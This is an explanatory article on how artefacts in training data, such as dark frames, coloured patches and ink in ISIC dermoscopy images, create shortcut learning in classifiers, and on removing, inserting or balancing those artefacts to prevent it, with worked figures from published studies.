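# Removing, inserting and balancing artefacts in training data to prevent spurious correlations

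## How an artefact in the data becomes a rule in the model

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "benign" or "malignant" to a photograph of a mole, or a word to a speech recording. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, so the model learns whatever rule produces that match rather than one written by a programmer. The examples also contain details irrelevant to the task. A photograph of a mole, for instance, is affected by the lens and the lighting, and perhaps shows a ruler lying on the skin. If one of these details correlates with the label in the training data, the model can score well by using it, then fail on images where the correlation no longer holds.

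Engineers can address the problem by changing how the model learns, or they can instead change the data by erasing the ruler, adding rulers at random to other photographs, varying all the images broadly, or rebalancing the collection. Researchers disagree about which of these works best and how much any of them can help.

A *cue* is any feature of an input that a model can use to predict the label, relevant or not. An *artefact* is a cue that comes from how the data was collected or processed. In a photograph of a mole, the pigment pattern and a ruler beside the mole can both be cues, but only the ruler is an artefact.

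### Dark frames in the ISIC archive

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that suppresses reflections from the skin's surface to make deeper layers visible. The largest public collection of these photographs belongs to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which works to improve the diagnosis of melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. Its archive holds over 500,000 public images of skin, gathered from leading clinical centres that each use a variety of devices. More than 120,000 of these images are dermoscopic, according to *IMA++* (2025). ISIC has also run yearly competitions since 2016, and researchers worldwide train skin-cancer classifiers on the competition datasets, which are named by year (ISIC 2019, ISIC 2020).

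Many dermoscopic photographs have dark corners, or a black ring around the whole picture, because the lens is round and the photograph is rectangular. Whether the ring shows depends mainly on the calibration of the dermatoscope, the camera's zoom and later processing, according to Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found some degree of this darkening in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019.

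A common artefact does no harm if it appears equally often in images of benign and malignant lesions, but frames appear more often in malignant ones. *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2025) reports frames in 104 of 2,001 benign images (5.2%) and 521 of 2,000 malignant ones (26.05%), based on pooled hand annotations of about 4,000 ISIC images. The second percentage divided by the first, which the paper calls the class ratio, is 5.01. A class ratio of 1 would mean that the artefact is equally frequent in both classes; hair, at 0.91, comes close.

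| | Frame | No frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 104 | 1,897 | 2,001 |
| Malignant | 521 | 1,479 | 2,000 |
| Total | 625 | 3,376 | 4,001 |

In the first column, 521 of the 625 framed images are malignant, so an image in this sample has about an 83% chance of being malignant if we know only that it has a frame. The chance is 44% (1,479 of 3,376) for images without a frame and 50% across the whole sample.

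The 83% applies to a sample in which half of the lesions are malignant, and in most clinics far fewer are. The class ratio still holds in those clinics if frames are as common within each class as they are in the sample. A frame then multiplies the odds of malignancy by 5.01, whatever the odds were before. If 2 lesions in 100 were malignant, a frame would raise the probability of malignancy from 2% to about 9%.

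Another set of ISIC images shows an association in the same direction. Pewton and colleagues extracted every image with dark corners from a dataset with equal numbers of melanoma and non-melanoma images. They then had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images to the extracted set to bring each class to 2,062. This implies that the images with dark corners included 2,062 melanomas and 569 other lesions, so 78% were melanoma. The size of the association surely depends on how faint a shadow an annotator counts and on which images were sampled, but its direction looks reliable.

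Malignant cells do not darken the corners of a photograph, so something else must link dark corners to melanoma. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both which label is common and how the input looks or sounds, and the clinic is the obvious candidate. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found dark corners in 92.0% of the images in PH2, a collection from a single Portuguese hospital, but in only 1.7% of those in Derm7pt, which comes from a dermoscopy atlas. If a clinic whose equipment produces dark corners also contributes a large share of the melanomas, dark corners will be correlated with melanoma in the pooled archive. Lesion size may also play a part, since a dermatologist who zooms in far enough to crop out the dark corners may also crop the edges of a large lesion. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

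The link between frame and diagnosis is a *spurious correlation*: it holds in the dataset but not in the conditions of use, where the next clinic may crop its pictures or own a different lens. Data collection created this one. Others exist in the world already, as a survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), points out with the example of waterbirds, which really do appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Whether a classifier may use the water depends on what it is for. (The same survey complains, with reason, that many machine-learning papers say "confounder" when they mean the misleading cue itself.)

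A *shortcut* is a decision rule learned by a model that relies on a spurious correlation in the training data. A model trained on data containing such a correlation may not learn the shortcut.

### Why ordinary training uses the frame

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for an example lies from the correct label:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

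Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and f_θ the model with parameters θ. No term in the formula distinguishes a lesion from a frame. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model trained this way will prioritise a cue that correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

The counts above show how much a model can gain by using the frame. A model with no information does best by giving every image a 50% chance of malignancy, for an average logarithmic loss of 0.693. A model that could detect only the frame would predict 83% or 44%, depending on whether the frame was present, and its loss would fall to 0.649. The gain is modest, but training does not penalise the model for using the frame, and when a lesion's own features are ambiguous, the frame can change the prediction.

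Frames are also easy to detect because they are large, dark and always at the edge, while the signs of melanoma are subtle and varied. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their set-up, the correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third binary input agrees with the label in most examples but has no real connection to it. During training, the weight on this third input grows exponentially fast. Once that weight is large, the network classifies most examples correctly with a wide margin, so training makes smaller corrections and the real signal stays suppressed. As the number of input dimensions grows,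 accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the misleading input agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it disagrees. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the misleading input were absent.

The theorem covers only the extreme case in which the disagreeing examples become vanishingly rare. For a correlation of constant strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real signal, without forgetting the misleading one. The frames are far from the extreme case. If a frame is taken to mean "malignant" and its absence "benign", frame and diagnosis disagree in 1,583 of the 4,001 images, or 40%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a second theoretical result, in which the order of learning depends on a trade-off between how strong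 the spurious feature is and how reliably it goes with the label. On that view, a frame would have to be visible enough to compensate for its low reliability to be learned first. Theory therefore makes a frame shortcut plausible, but only a test on a trained model can establish that there is one.

Exceptions in the data do not always stop a model from learning a shortcut. The 104 benign images with frames contradict the shortcut, and to classify them correctly without memorising them, a model would have to use features of the lesion. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that a large network can instead memorise them one by one, and so reach a low training loss while still relying on the shortcut.

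The usual check does not catch the problem either. Developers normally train on part of the dataset and report accuracy on a random part they held back. A random split of the ISIC sample leaves frames about five times as common among the malignant images in both parts, so the shortcut improves accuracy in the test just as it did in training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how performance stays high through model selection and evaluation, then drops when the model reaches a setting where the cue has changed or disappeared. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there.

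### What a change to the data has to achieve

If the trouble is that a frame changes the probability of the label, the aim of every data-side remedy can be written as a condition on the training set. With Y for the label and C for the cue,

P(Y | C) = P(Y)

for every value of C. The label's probability given the cue should equal its probability without it. In the ISIC sample the left-hand side for "malignant" is 0.83 with a frame and 0.44 without one, and the right-hand side is 0.50. When the condition holds, the class ratio is 1 and a rule based on the frame alone no longer lowers the loss.

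Three kinds of change to the training data can keep a model from relying on an artefact. *Removal* edits the inputs before training so that the artefact is no longer visible or audible, for instance by cropping, or by *inpainting*, which fills a masked region with plausible generated pixels. If no image shows a frame, frames cannot predict the label. *Random insertion* adds the artefact to training inputs at random, regardless of the label, so that its presence predicts the diagnosis less well. Targeted data augmentation, the method of Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, works this way. *Balancing* adds, drops or reweights examples until the artefact stops predicting the label. All three change the examples and keep the same loss formula. Methods such as group distributionally robust optimisation instead change the training objective, in this case by minimising the loss of the worst-off group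 rather than the average loss.

Balancing is the easiest to carry out in theory. One could drop 417 of the 521 framed malignant images and 418 of the 1,897 unframed benign ones, leaving 104 of each class with a frame and 1,479 of each without. This would discard 835 images, a fifth of the sample. Reweighting keeps them all by counting each framed benign image 5.01 times as much as a framed malignant one, with a smaller correction among the unframed images. But the 104 framed benign images would then carry half the total weight of the framed images, and reweighting could not balance the classes if there were no framed benign images at all. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) includes a requirement of this kind, called overlap, among its formal assumptions.

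The condition is also weaker than it looks because it concerns only one cue at a time. A cue that is useless alone may still be informative when combined with another, such as a frame in images from one hospital. Photographs contain many cues, and some researchers argue that no dataset can satisfy the condition for all of them.

### Measuring whether a model relies on a cue

A model can rely on a shortcut and still have high accuracy on an ordinary test set, so studies of these remedies need other measures. The most direct is the *counterfactual insertion test*, in which an experimenter records the model's prediction for every test image, adds the artefact to every image, runs the model again, and counts the predictions that changed. A model that ignores the artefact should have a count of zero.

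Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues ran the test on three networks trained in the ordinary way on ISIC 2020. Before frames were inserted, the network with the highest F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, was a Vision Transformer at 88.85%. This network processes an image as a set of patches. Inserting frames switched 66.59% of its predictions, all from benign to malignant, and reduced its F1 to 32.22%. EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network with a slightly lower original F1 of 86.56%, switched 6.70% of its predictions. Choosing between these two networks by their original F1 would therefore have favoured the one that depended far more on frames.

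The count of switched predictions measures changes rather than errors, so a model that called every lesion benign would get a perfect zero. The count therefore has to be read alongside accuracy or F1. A switch also doesn't show why the model is sensitive to an artefact. Inserting rulers moved most of the switched predictions towards benign, even though rulers in the hand-annotated sample are somewhat more common among malignant lesions (29.3%) than benign ones (21.1%). Either the training images differed from the annotated ones in this respect, or a pasted ruler affects a network in ways that have little to do with the correlation.

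*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group of test images that share a label and a cue, and it can be measured without editing images. For the frames, the groups are the four inner cells of the table. A crude rule that calls every framed lesion malignant and every other lesion benign is right on 2,418 of the 4,001 images, or 60%, but it is wrong on every framed benign lesion and every unframed malignant one, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. To use the measure, someone must have labelled the cue, and the group that matters is often tiny. A test set made from a tenth of the ISIC sample would contain about ten framed benign images, so a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender, who deliberately worked with scarce data and strong correlations, found that the shortage of such examples in validation sets made choosing between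 models unreliable.

The remaining measure is *testing on data from another source*, where the spurious correlation may well be absent. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), for example, trained on ISIC 2019 and tested on PH2, Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20, a set of ordinary clinical photographs. Frames are distributed differently in these datasets, so a model that uses them as a shortcut should raise far too many false alarms on PH2, where nearly every image has dark corners, and gain almost nothing from the shortcut on Derm7pt. This test comes closest to a hospital adopting a model that someone else trained, and it can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. It is poor at identifying them, because cameras, patients and the mix of diagnoses change along with the frames, and a drop in accuracy may therefore have several causes. If the second source has the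 same spurious correlation as the first, accuracy will not drop at all.

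## The case for removing artefacts before training

Removing frames from all the training pictures prevents a model from learning a rule about them. Reweighting can prevent this only if some pictures break the rule.

Sometimes an artefact appears in only one class. Many ISIC photographs show a brightly coloured oval patch on the skin beside the mole. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta and colleagues (2021) used 21,804 ISIC images and found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign ones (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Reweighting can't balance this set because no malignant image has a patch. Dropping every image with a patch would balance it but discard nearly half the benign examples, whereas removing the patches from the images keeps them all.

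A cleaned dataset can also be used with any architecture. Nauta and colleagues point out that cleaning changes only the data, so it works equally for methods that are not neural networks. Other teams can also reuse one team's work. For example, Wegley and colleagues have published masks (black-and-white images that mark an artefact's pixels) for ISIC 2019. Besides the darkened edges, the masks cover rulers in 3,445 images and surgical ink in 621.

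Some artefacts are worth removing even when they carry almost no information about the label. Hair, for instance, hides texture and breaks up the outline of the lesion.

### Cropping and masking

Cropping is the simplest method, and its best result comes from a study of surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without markings in gentian violet, a purple ink. They gave the pictures to a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its *specificity*, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, was 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with it, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58 among the 107 benign lesions. When the researchers cropped the ink out by hand, false alarms fell to 3, and *sensitivity*, the share of melanomas the network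 caught, was 100%.

The network did better on cropped pictures than on pictures that had never had ink in them, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. The network may have been reacting to something else in the surrounding skin, or benefited from a closer view of the lesion. The study is small, and it cropped the test images of a finished model rather than the training images. It suggests that the training data contained more ink beside melanomas than beside benign moles, and advises doctors to keep ink out of pictures meant for a network.

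Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, thought it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. They also objected that cropping is costly, because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing anything important.

Masking goes further than cropping and blackens everything outside the object. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2020), in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, compared the two on melanomas and ordinary moles from ISIC 2018. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to the lesion or to the background, supplied the outlines. They then trained the same classifier on five versions of the images:

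| Version of the images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.933 |
| Border blackened (30% of the area) | 0.882 | 0.781 | 0.899 |
| Everything outside a central circle blackened | 0.883 | 0.789 | 0.899 |
| Everything outside the lesion and a thin margin blackened | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| Cropped to a rectangle around the lesion | 0.911 | 0.799 | 0.929 |

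All three kinds of masking reduced accuracy significantly, and cropping did not. Nunnari and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses. The border may have held artefacts that revealed the diagnosis, in which case a model without them should score worse on test images from the same archive, and the drop would show that masking had worked. Alternatively, the surrounding skin may have held medical information, and masking removed it. Testing within one archive cannot show which explanation is correct.

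Because the network took images of a fixed size, a cropped lesion filled more of the input and showed more detail, an advantage unrelated to artefacts. But the researchers had to discard 173 images in which the predicted outline was implausibly small, and a rectangle around a lesion still includes some skin and any ink or ruler close to it.

### Digital hair removal

Neither cropping nor masking helps with a hair that lies across the mole. The usual remedy is an algorithm called DullRazor. According to *Class-balanced dermoscopic lesion segmentation using MoG-LISA and optimized Swin-UNet* (2026), DullRazor detects hair-like structures, turns them into a mask, and fills the mask from the surrounding pixels.

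Detection relies on an operation called *closing*. The algorithm replaces each pixel with the brightest value in its neighbourhood, then replaces each pixel of the result with the darkest value in its neighbourhood. Dark strands narrower than the neighbourhood vanish, while broad dark areas return to roughly their original shape. Subtracting the original image leaves only the strands:

BH(I) = (I • B) − I

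Here I is the greyscale image, B is the neighbourhood and • stands for closing. Suppose a hair has a brightness of 60 and the skin around it has a brightness of 180. Closing raises the hair's pixels to 180, so BH is 120 there. In the middle of a wide, evenly dark mole, closing changes nothing, so BH is 0.

The hair-removal method in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (2026) uses a cross-shaped neighbourhood 17 pixels across and a detection threshold of 10. It widens the mask to cover the full thickness of each hair, then fills the masked area with Telea's algorithm, which works inwards from the edge and estimates each missing pixel from known pixels nearby.

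But parts of a lesion can also be thin and dark. Many moles have a *pigment network*, a mesh of fine brown lines that dermatologists use in diagnosis. The framework's developers report that their settings leave it intact. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* (2026), a review, warns however that vessels, pigment networks and streaks can all resemble hair, and that the filling may add artificial texture or colour.

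Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list what annotators most often confuse with each type of artefact. Ink resembles the blue-white veil, a bluish haze over a lesion that can be a sign of melanoma, and bubbles in the contact gel resemble small pale cysts. An automatic remover that makes these mistakes deletes medical evidence from the training set, which could be worse than leaving the artefact in.

More recent hair removers learn from hand-drawn masks instead of following a fixed rule. *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025) adapts a general segmentation model to hair, and Wegley and colleagues used a network called ChimeraNet for both hair and rulers. On an earlier dataset, ChimeraNet had classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index was only 0.65. This index is the number of pixels marked as hair by both the network and the human annotators, divided by the number marked by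 either. It is more informative than pixel accuracy here because hair covers so little of a picture that a network can miss much of it and still classify nearly every pixel correctly.

People therefore had to check the masks and correct them where necessary. For ink and dark edges, annotators made the masks entirely by hand in image-editing software, brushing around each ink mark and fitting a circle to the clear part of each darkened image. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks, and two checked the dark-edge masks. This is a lot of labour for one dataset, although other teams can now use the masks.

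### Filling larger holes

Telea's algorithm suits hairs, which are only a few pixels wide. In a hole the size of a coloured patch, it has little nearby information to use and tends to leave a smear. Filling larger holes requires a model that has learned what the missing region usually looks like. Developers train such a model to reconstruct hidden parts of intact images.

*PCXR-Copilot* (2026) applies the idea to chest X-rays of children, which often show tubes and drains. One network marks the devices, and a second, adapted from an inpainting model called LaMa, fills the marked regions. The developers widened the masks for breathing tubes and chest drains 13 times, adding about 26 pixels on each side, and those for most other devices twice. A mask that is too narrow leaves a rim of the device that the inpainter can copy into the filled region, but widening the mask replaces more of the real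 anatomy with the inpainter's guess.

Diffusion models can produce more convincing detail. They begin with random noise in the hole and remove it step by step, guided by the surrounding image and sometimes by a text prompt. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) describes using diffusion inpainting on photographs of skin to erase the lesions themselves, rather than artefacts, and obtain matching pictures of healthy skin. The prompt specified "healthy, smooth, normal human skin", and a negative prompt ruled out "lesion, hole, transparent, eye". Human reviewers rejected 25 of the 334 results (7%) because of visible flaws, but a classifier may respond to subtler flaws that the reviewers missed.

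*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses diffusion to remove or add features such as pacemakers and chest drains, to test whether a classifier depends on them. *DDB* (2025) uses diffusion inpainting to create extra training examples that balance a dataset. Both projects show that diffusion models can edit local features plausibly, but they don't show that a classifier trained on diffusion-cleaned images is more reliable. An older experiment with a weaker inpainter is more useful for that question.

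### Replacing the coloured patches with skin

Nauta and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from finding the artefact to retraining the classifier. For the classifier, they used VGG16, a standard convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrained only its final layers. They trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest.

The researchers located the patches using masks from an earlier study, which had divided each image into small regions of similar colour and selected those that differed most from average skin. Some masks did not fully cover the patch. If a sliver of blue remains, the inpainter may fill the hole with blue, restoring the patch instead of removing it, so they widened every mask by about four pixels on each side.

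They then adapted to skin an inpainting network that had been trained to fill holes in pictures of celebrities' faces. For the new training, they used only images without patches and cut random ovals near the edges, where patches usually lie. Since these images contained no patches, the network learned to fill such holes with skin.

Before relying on the inpainter, the researchers tested whether inpainted pixels alone would change the classifier's predictions. They inpainted random ovals in test images that had no patches and compared the predictions before and after. Most barely changed, but sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870, often because an oval had covered part of the lesion. In a few cases, the oval had erased a ruler and the predicted probability of malignancy fell, which hints that the classifier was also using rulers as a shortcut.

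Finally, they replaced every patch in the training set with generated skin and trained a new classifier of the same design. They tested both classifiers on benign images with the patches removed and on malignant images with patches pasted beside the lesions. They excluded malignant images in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of the 492 in the test set.

| Test images | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
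|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patches replaced with skin | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, as photographed | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Removal clearly worked for the benign images. The original model misclassified about a fifth of them once their patches were removed, so it had been using the patches. The retrained model did almost equally well with and without the patches. Retraining also did little harm elsewhere. On the full test set, sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.868, while specificity rose from 0.750 to 0.775.

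The malignant images are the more important test, because a missed melanoma can kill. A pasted patch made the original model miss about four in five of them. If the masks worked, the retrained model's training data contained no intact patches, yet pasting one into the test images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. That drop is less than half the original model's, but still too large for clinical use.

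The large drops disappeared when the researchers filled the same areas with generated skin instead of patches, so the drops were caused by the patches themselves and not by covering something informative. The researchers suggest that the model's response to a patch is unreliable because a patch is now unlike anything in the training data. Training on cleaned images gives a model no reason to use patches, but it also never penalises the model for reacting to them.

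I would expect unfamiliarity alone to push predictions in different directions, but the patch lowered the predicted probability of malignancy in 93.4% of the images.

 Traces of colour left behind in the benign training images may have contributed.

Nauta and colleagues also worry that removal may replace one artefact with another. Every patch was in a benign image, so every inpainted region in the cleaned training set was too. A model that can recognise generated skin could learn to associate it with benign lesions. They saw little evidence of this, but their results don't rule it out. When they inpainted random ovals in the patch-free test images, the original model lost 3.2 percentage points of sensitivity and the retrained model lost 7.5, from 0.868 to 0.793. Specificity rose by 2.2 points for the original model and 4.6 for the retrained one. Inpainting thus shifted the retrained model's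 predictions towards "benign" about twice as much as the original's, as would happen if generated skin had become a weak cue. The difference in sensitivity comes to only about 20 lesions, so chance may explain part of it. As a precaution, the researchers propose inpainting random regions of other training images as well, so that generated skin appears in both classes.

### Dark corners that a model has never seen

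The dark-corner study by Pewton and colleagues separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of imperfect removal. They labelled 10,250 images, put the 6,126 without dark corners into the training and validation sets, and used the other 4,124, which all had dark corners, for testing. This selection gives a training set like one produced by perfect removal, with no leftover traces or inpainted pixels.

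A network trained on these images could not have learned from them to associate dark corners with melanoma. Even so, when the corners were large, it classified almost every lesion as melanoma, with a specificity of 0.01. The researchers connect this tendency with the dark brown or black colour of common melanomas. A large black area may resemble the features the network had learned to associate with melanoma.

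They then inpainted the corners in the test images, using Telea's algorithm and another classical method called Navier-Stokes:

| Test images | Treatment | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large corners | None | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Large corners | Navier-Stokes | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Large corners | Telea | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Small corners | None | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
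| Small corners | Telea | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

For large corners, inpainting corrected the classification of up to half of the benign lesions, though the network also missed more melanomas. For small corners, it made almost no difference. Across all sizes, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, whereas the same network had reached 0.82 on validation images without dark corners. Most of that gap must come from something other than the visible dark corners. The test images may differ from the validation images in equipment or mix of lesions, or the crude inpainting may have caused new errors.

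Pewton and colleagues concluded that inpainting required a lot of computation for a marginal gain, and recommended further work on adding synthetic corners to the training images instead. Their experiment is a fair test of cleaning images when the model is used, but it did not include a model trained on inpainted images, so it provides less evidence about removal before training than the coloured-patch study does.

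### Where removal works best

Removal works best when people can see the artefact and outline it. Nauta and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. A mask can isolate a patch with a clear edge, but not a colour cast from a particular camera, which affects every pixel. Developers can sometimes correct the whole image instead, as in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, where the software estimates the colour of the light and rescales the red, green and blue channels to compensate.

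The artefact should also not overlap the object. Removing a ruler from the edge of a photograph loses nothing needed for the diagnosis. Ink is less predictable, and Wegley and colleagues looked for it on the skin, on hair and on the lesion itself. Where ink covers the lesion, cropping cannot remove it and any inpainted tissue is made up. The same is true of a dark corner that hides the edge of a large mole.

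Finally, the artefact must be absent when the model is in use, or the hospital must remove it from new images too. The coloured-patch results allow a rough estimate of the effect on sensitivity. Suppose a hospital inpaints patches in every new photograph, and sensitivity for malignant lesions is 0.839 when the software removes the patch and 0.512 when it misses it. If the software misses one patch in ten, sensitivity for malignant lesions with patches would be about 0.81, compared with 0.51 without any cleaning. The *PCXR-Copilot* software removes tubes and drains from each X-ray before it measures anything, so a device reaches the later stages only if the segmentation network has missed some of it.

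## The case for inserting known artefacts at random

Removing an artefact from the training images never penalises a model for reacting to it. Nauta and colleagues retrained a classifier on cleaned images, and it still missed about half of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch. Random insertion adds that penalty. If frames surround benign and malignant lesions alike, a model that treats a frame as a sign of melanoma will misjudge many benign lesions during training, and training will adjust its parameters to reduce those errors.

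Supporters also argue that adding an artefact is easier than erasing one. Wegley and colleagues fitted circles by hand to thousands of darkened photographs, while Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used only six templates to insert frames into their training images.

### The artefact as a mathematical operation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, gave the idea a formal basis, which they call Class Artifact Compensation. (Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) They start from a *forward artefact model*, a function h that takes an example without the artefact and returns an estimate of the same example with it. A backward model does the reverse. The simplest forward model shifts every example by the same amount:

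h(x) = x + v

Here x is the example written as a list of numbers, and v is the average of the examples with the artefact minus the average of those without it. Both averages come from the same class, because otherwise v would also contain some of the difference between the classes.

The researchers illustrate this with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability, f(x) = σ(w·x + b). Each example is a point on a plane. Height alone separates class A from class B, but an artefact has moved some class A points to the right. If the clean class A points average (0, 1) and the shifted ones average (3, 1), then the shift v is (3, 0).

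Ordinary training tilts the line that divides the classes, because a position far to the right now indicates class A. Adding the artefact v to some of the class B points and continuing training moves the line back almost to where it would lie without the artefact. Adding v to an example changes the model's weighted sum by w·v, and once the artefact appears in both classes, training pushes w·v towards zero.

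For photographs, they treat an artefact as something blended into the picture:

h(x)ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)xᵢ + αᵢzᵢ

In this formula, xᵢ is the original brightness of pixel i, zᵢ is the brightness of the artefact there, and αᵢ is the artefact's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). If a white watermark with a brightness of 255 and an opacity of 0.4 covers skin with a brightness of 180, the result is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 255 = 210. Anyone who knows the watermark's brightness and opacity can recover the original, since (210 − 102) / 0.6 = 180. But if the opacity is 1, the result is 255 whatever the skin looked like, so a solid artefact can be added exactly but removed only by guessing what it covered.

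Some artefacts have no fixed pattern of pixels. Many photographs labelled "stole" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show the garment on a mannequin, and the mannequin's head varies from picture to picture. For such cases, Anders and colleagues insert the artefact into the network's internal representation of the image:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Now x is a list of activations in one layer, v is a direction of length 1 that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and z is the average of these activations over images with the artefact. The formula replaces the part of x that lies along v with the corresponding part of z and leaves the rest of x unchanged. If z is instead the average over images without the artefact, the formula erases the artefact.

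Erasing can work without retraining, which is a practical advantage. Delzer and Bender explain that a model with a shortcut already classifies clean examples correctly, so moving every example to the clean side of the representation can fix its predictions immediately. Moving every example to the artefact side would make the model assign all of them to the artefact's class until further training changed its rule. But erasing also alters examples that never had the artefact. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) reports a notable loss of accuracy on clean images after suppressing ten artefacts at once in this way.

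### Coloured digits and watermarked photographs

Anders and colleagues first tested insertion on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the training set, one for each digit, and in each version coloured a fifth of that digit's images. A small network trained on any version reached about 99% accuracy on test images coloured the same way. When the researchers coloured every test image, some networks lost little accuracy, but others fell to about 10%, the score for predicting the same digit every time. They then continued training with a fifth of the images of all ten digits coloured. Every network's accuracy on the fully coloured test set rose close to its accuracy on the ordinary one.

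The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The researchers used VGG16 and 100 of the dataset's 1,000 classes. They trained one copy of the network further with an artefact inserted at random, and another for equally long on unmodified images. Then they put the artefact into every validation image and compared the two copies.

Insertion helped most with the interlocking outline that many "jigsaw puzzle" pictures contain. The comparison network's accuracy collapsed when this outline covered every image, while the network trained with insertion kept about 50%. Insertion also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, and helped slightly with mannequin heads. It made little or no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a small shop watermark on cartons, or rounded picture corners, because the networks had hardly relied on these artefacts. Insertion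 never visibly reduced accuracy on unmodified images.

Inserting artefacts into the internal representation looked better still. At the best layer for each artefact, accuracy was almost as high with the artefact as without it. However, the researchers used the same direction v to insert the artefact in both training and testing, so a high score shows that the network ignores v, which may not match the artefact people see. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed a poor match for a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas. The network had become insensitive to v but still used much of the pattern.

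### Targeted data augmentation

*Data augmentation* means altering training examples at random, usually by flipping, rotating or recolouring them, to train a model on more varied data. In targeted data augmentation, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues choose alterations that match artefacts already found in the dataset.

The method has four steps:

1. Identify artefacts that may mislead the model. The researchers inspected skin images by hand and compared how often each artefact appeared in each class.
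2. Design a policy for imitating each artefact. For photographs this means pasting something in, but a policy could also swap a country of birth in a table or add city noise to birdsong.
3. Train as usual, except that each training image receives the artefact with probability p, whatever its label.
4. Evaluate the model on unmodified images, then run the counterfactual insertion test.

For frames, they prepared six round and rectangular black templates for training and five different ones for testing. They scaled and rotated the training templates at random. For rulers, they used 411 masks from an existing collection to cut real rulers out of some photographs and paste them into others. They also studied a dataset of faces labelled male or female, in which 11.19% of the men wore glasses but only 1.44% of the women. They placed one of 30 pairs of glasses at eye level, a third of the way down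 the face, without rotating or scaling it, since crooked glasses would look odd.

They trained three networks for five epochs (full passes through the data) at each of five values of p. The table shows the setting with the fewest switched predictions for each network, out of about 7,530 skin images:

| Network | Training | Predictions switched by a frame | F1, unmodified images | F1, frames inserted |
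|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 1,929 | 88.2% | 51.9% |
| DenseNet121 | Frames, p = 0.5 | 50 | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ordinary | 504 | 86.6% | 73.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frames, p = 0.25 | 187 | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| Vision Transformer | Ordinary | 5,014 | 88.9% | 32.2% |
| Vision Transformer | Frames, p = 1 | 87 | 90.3% | 88.5% |

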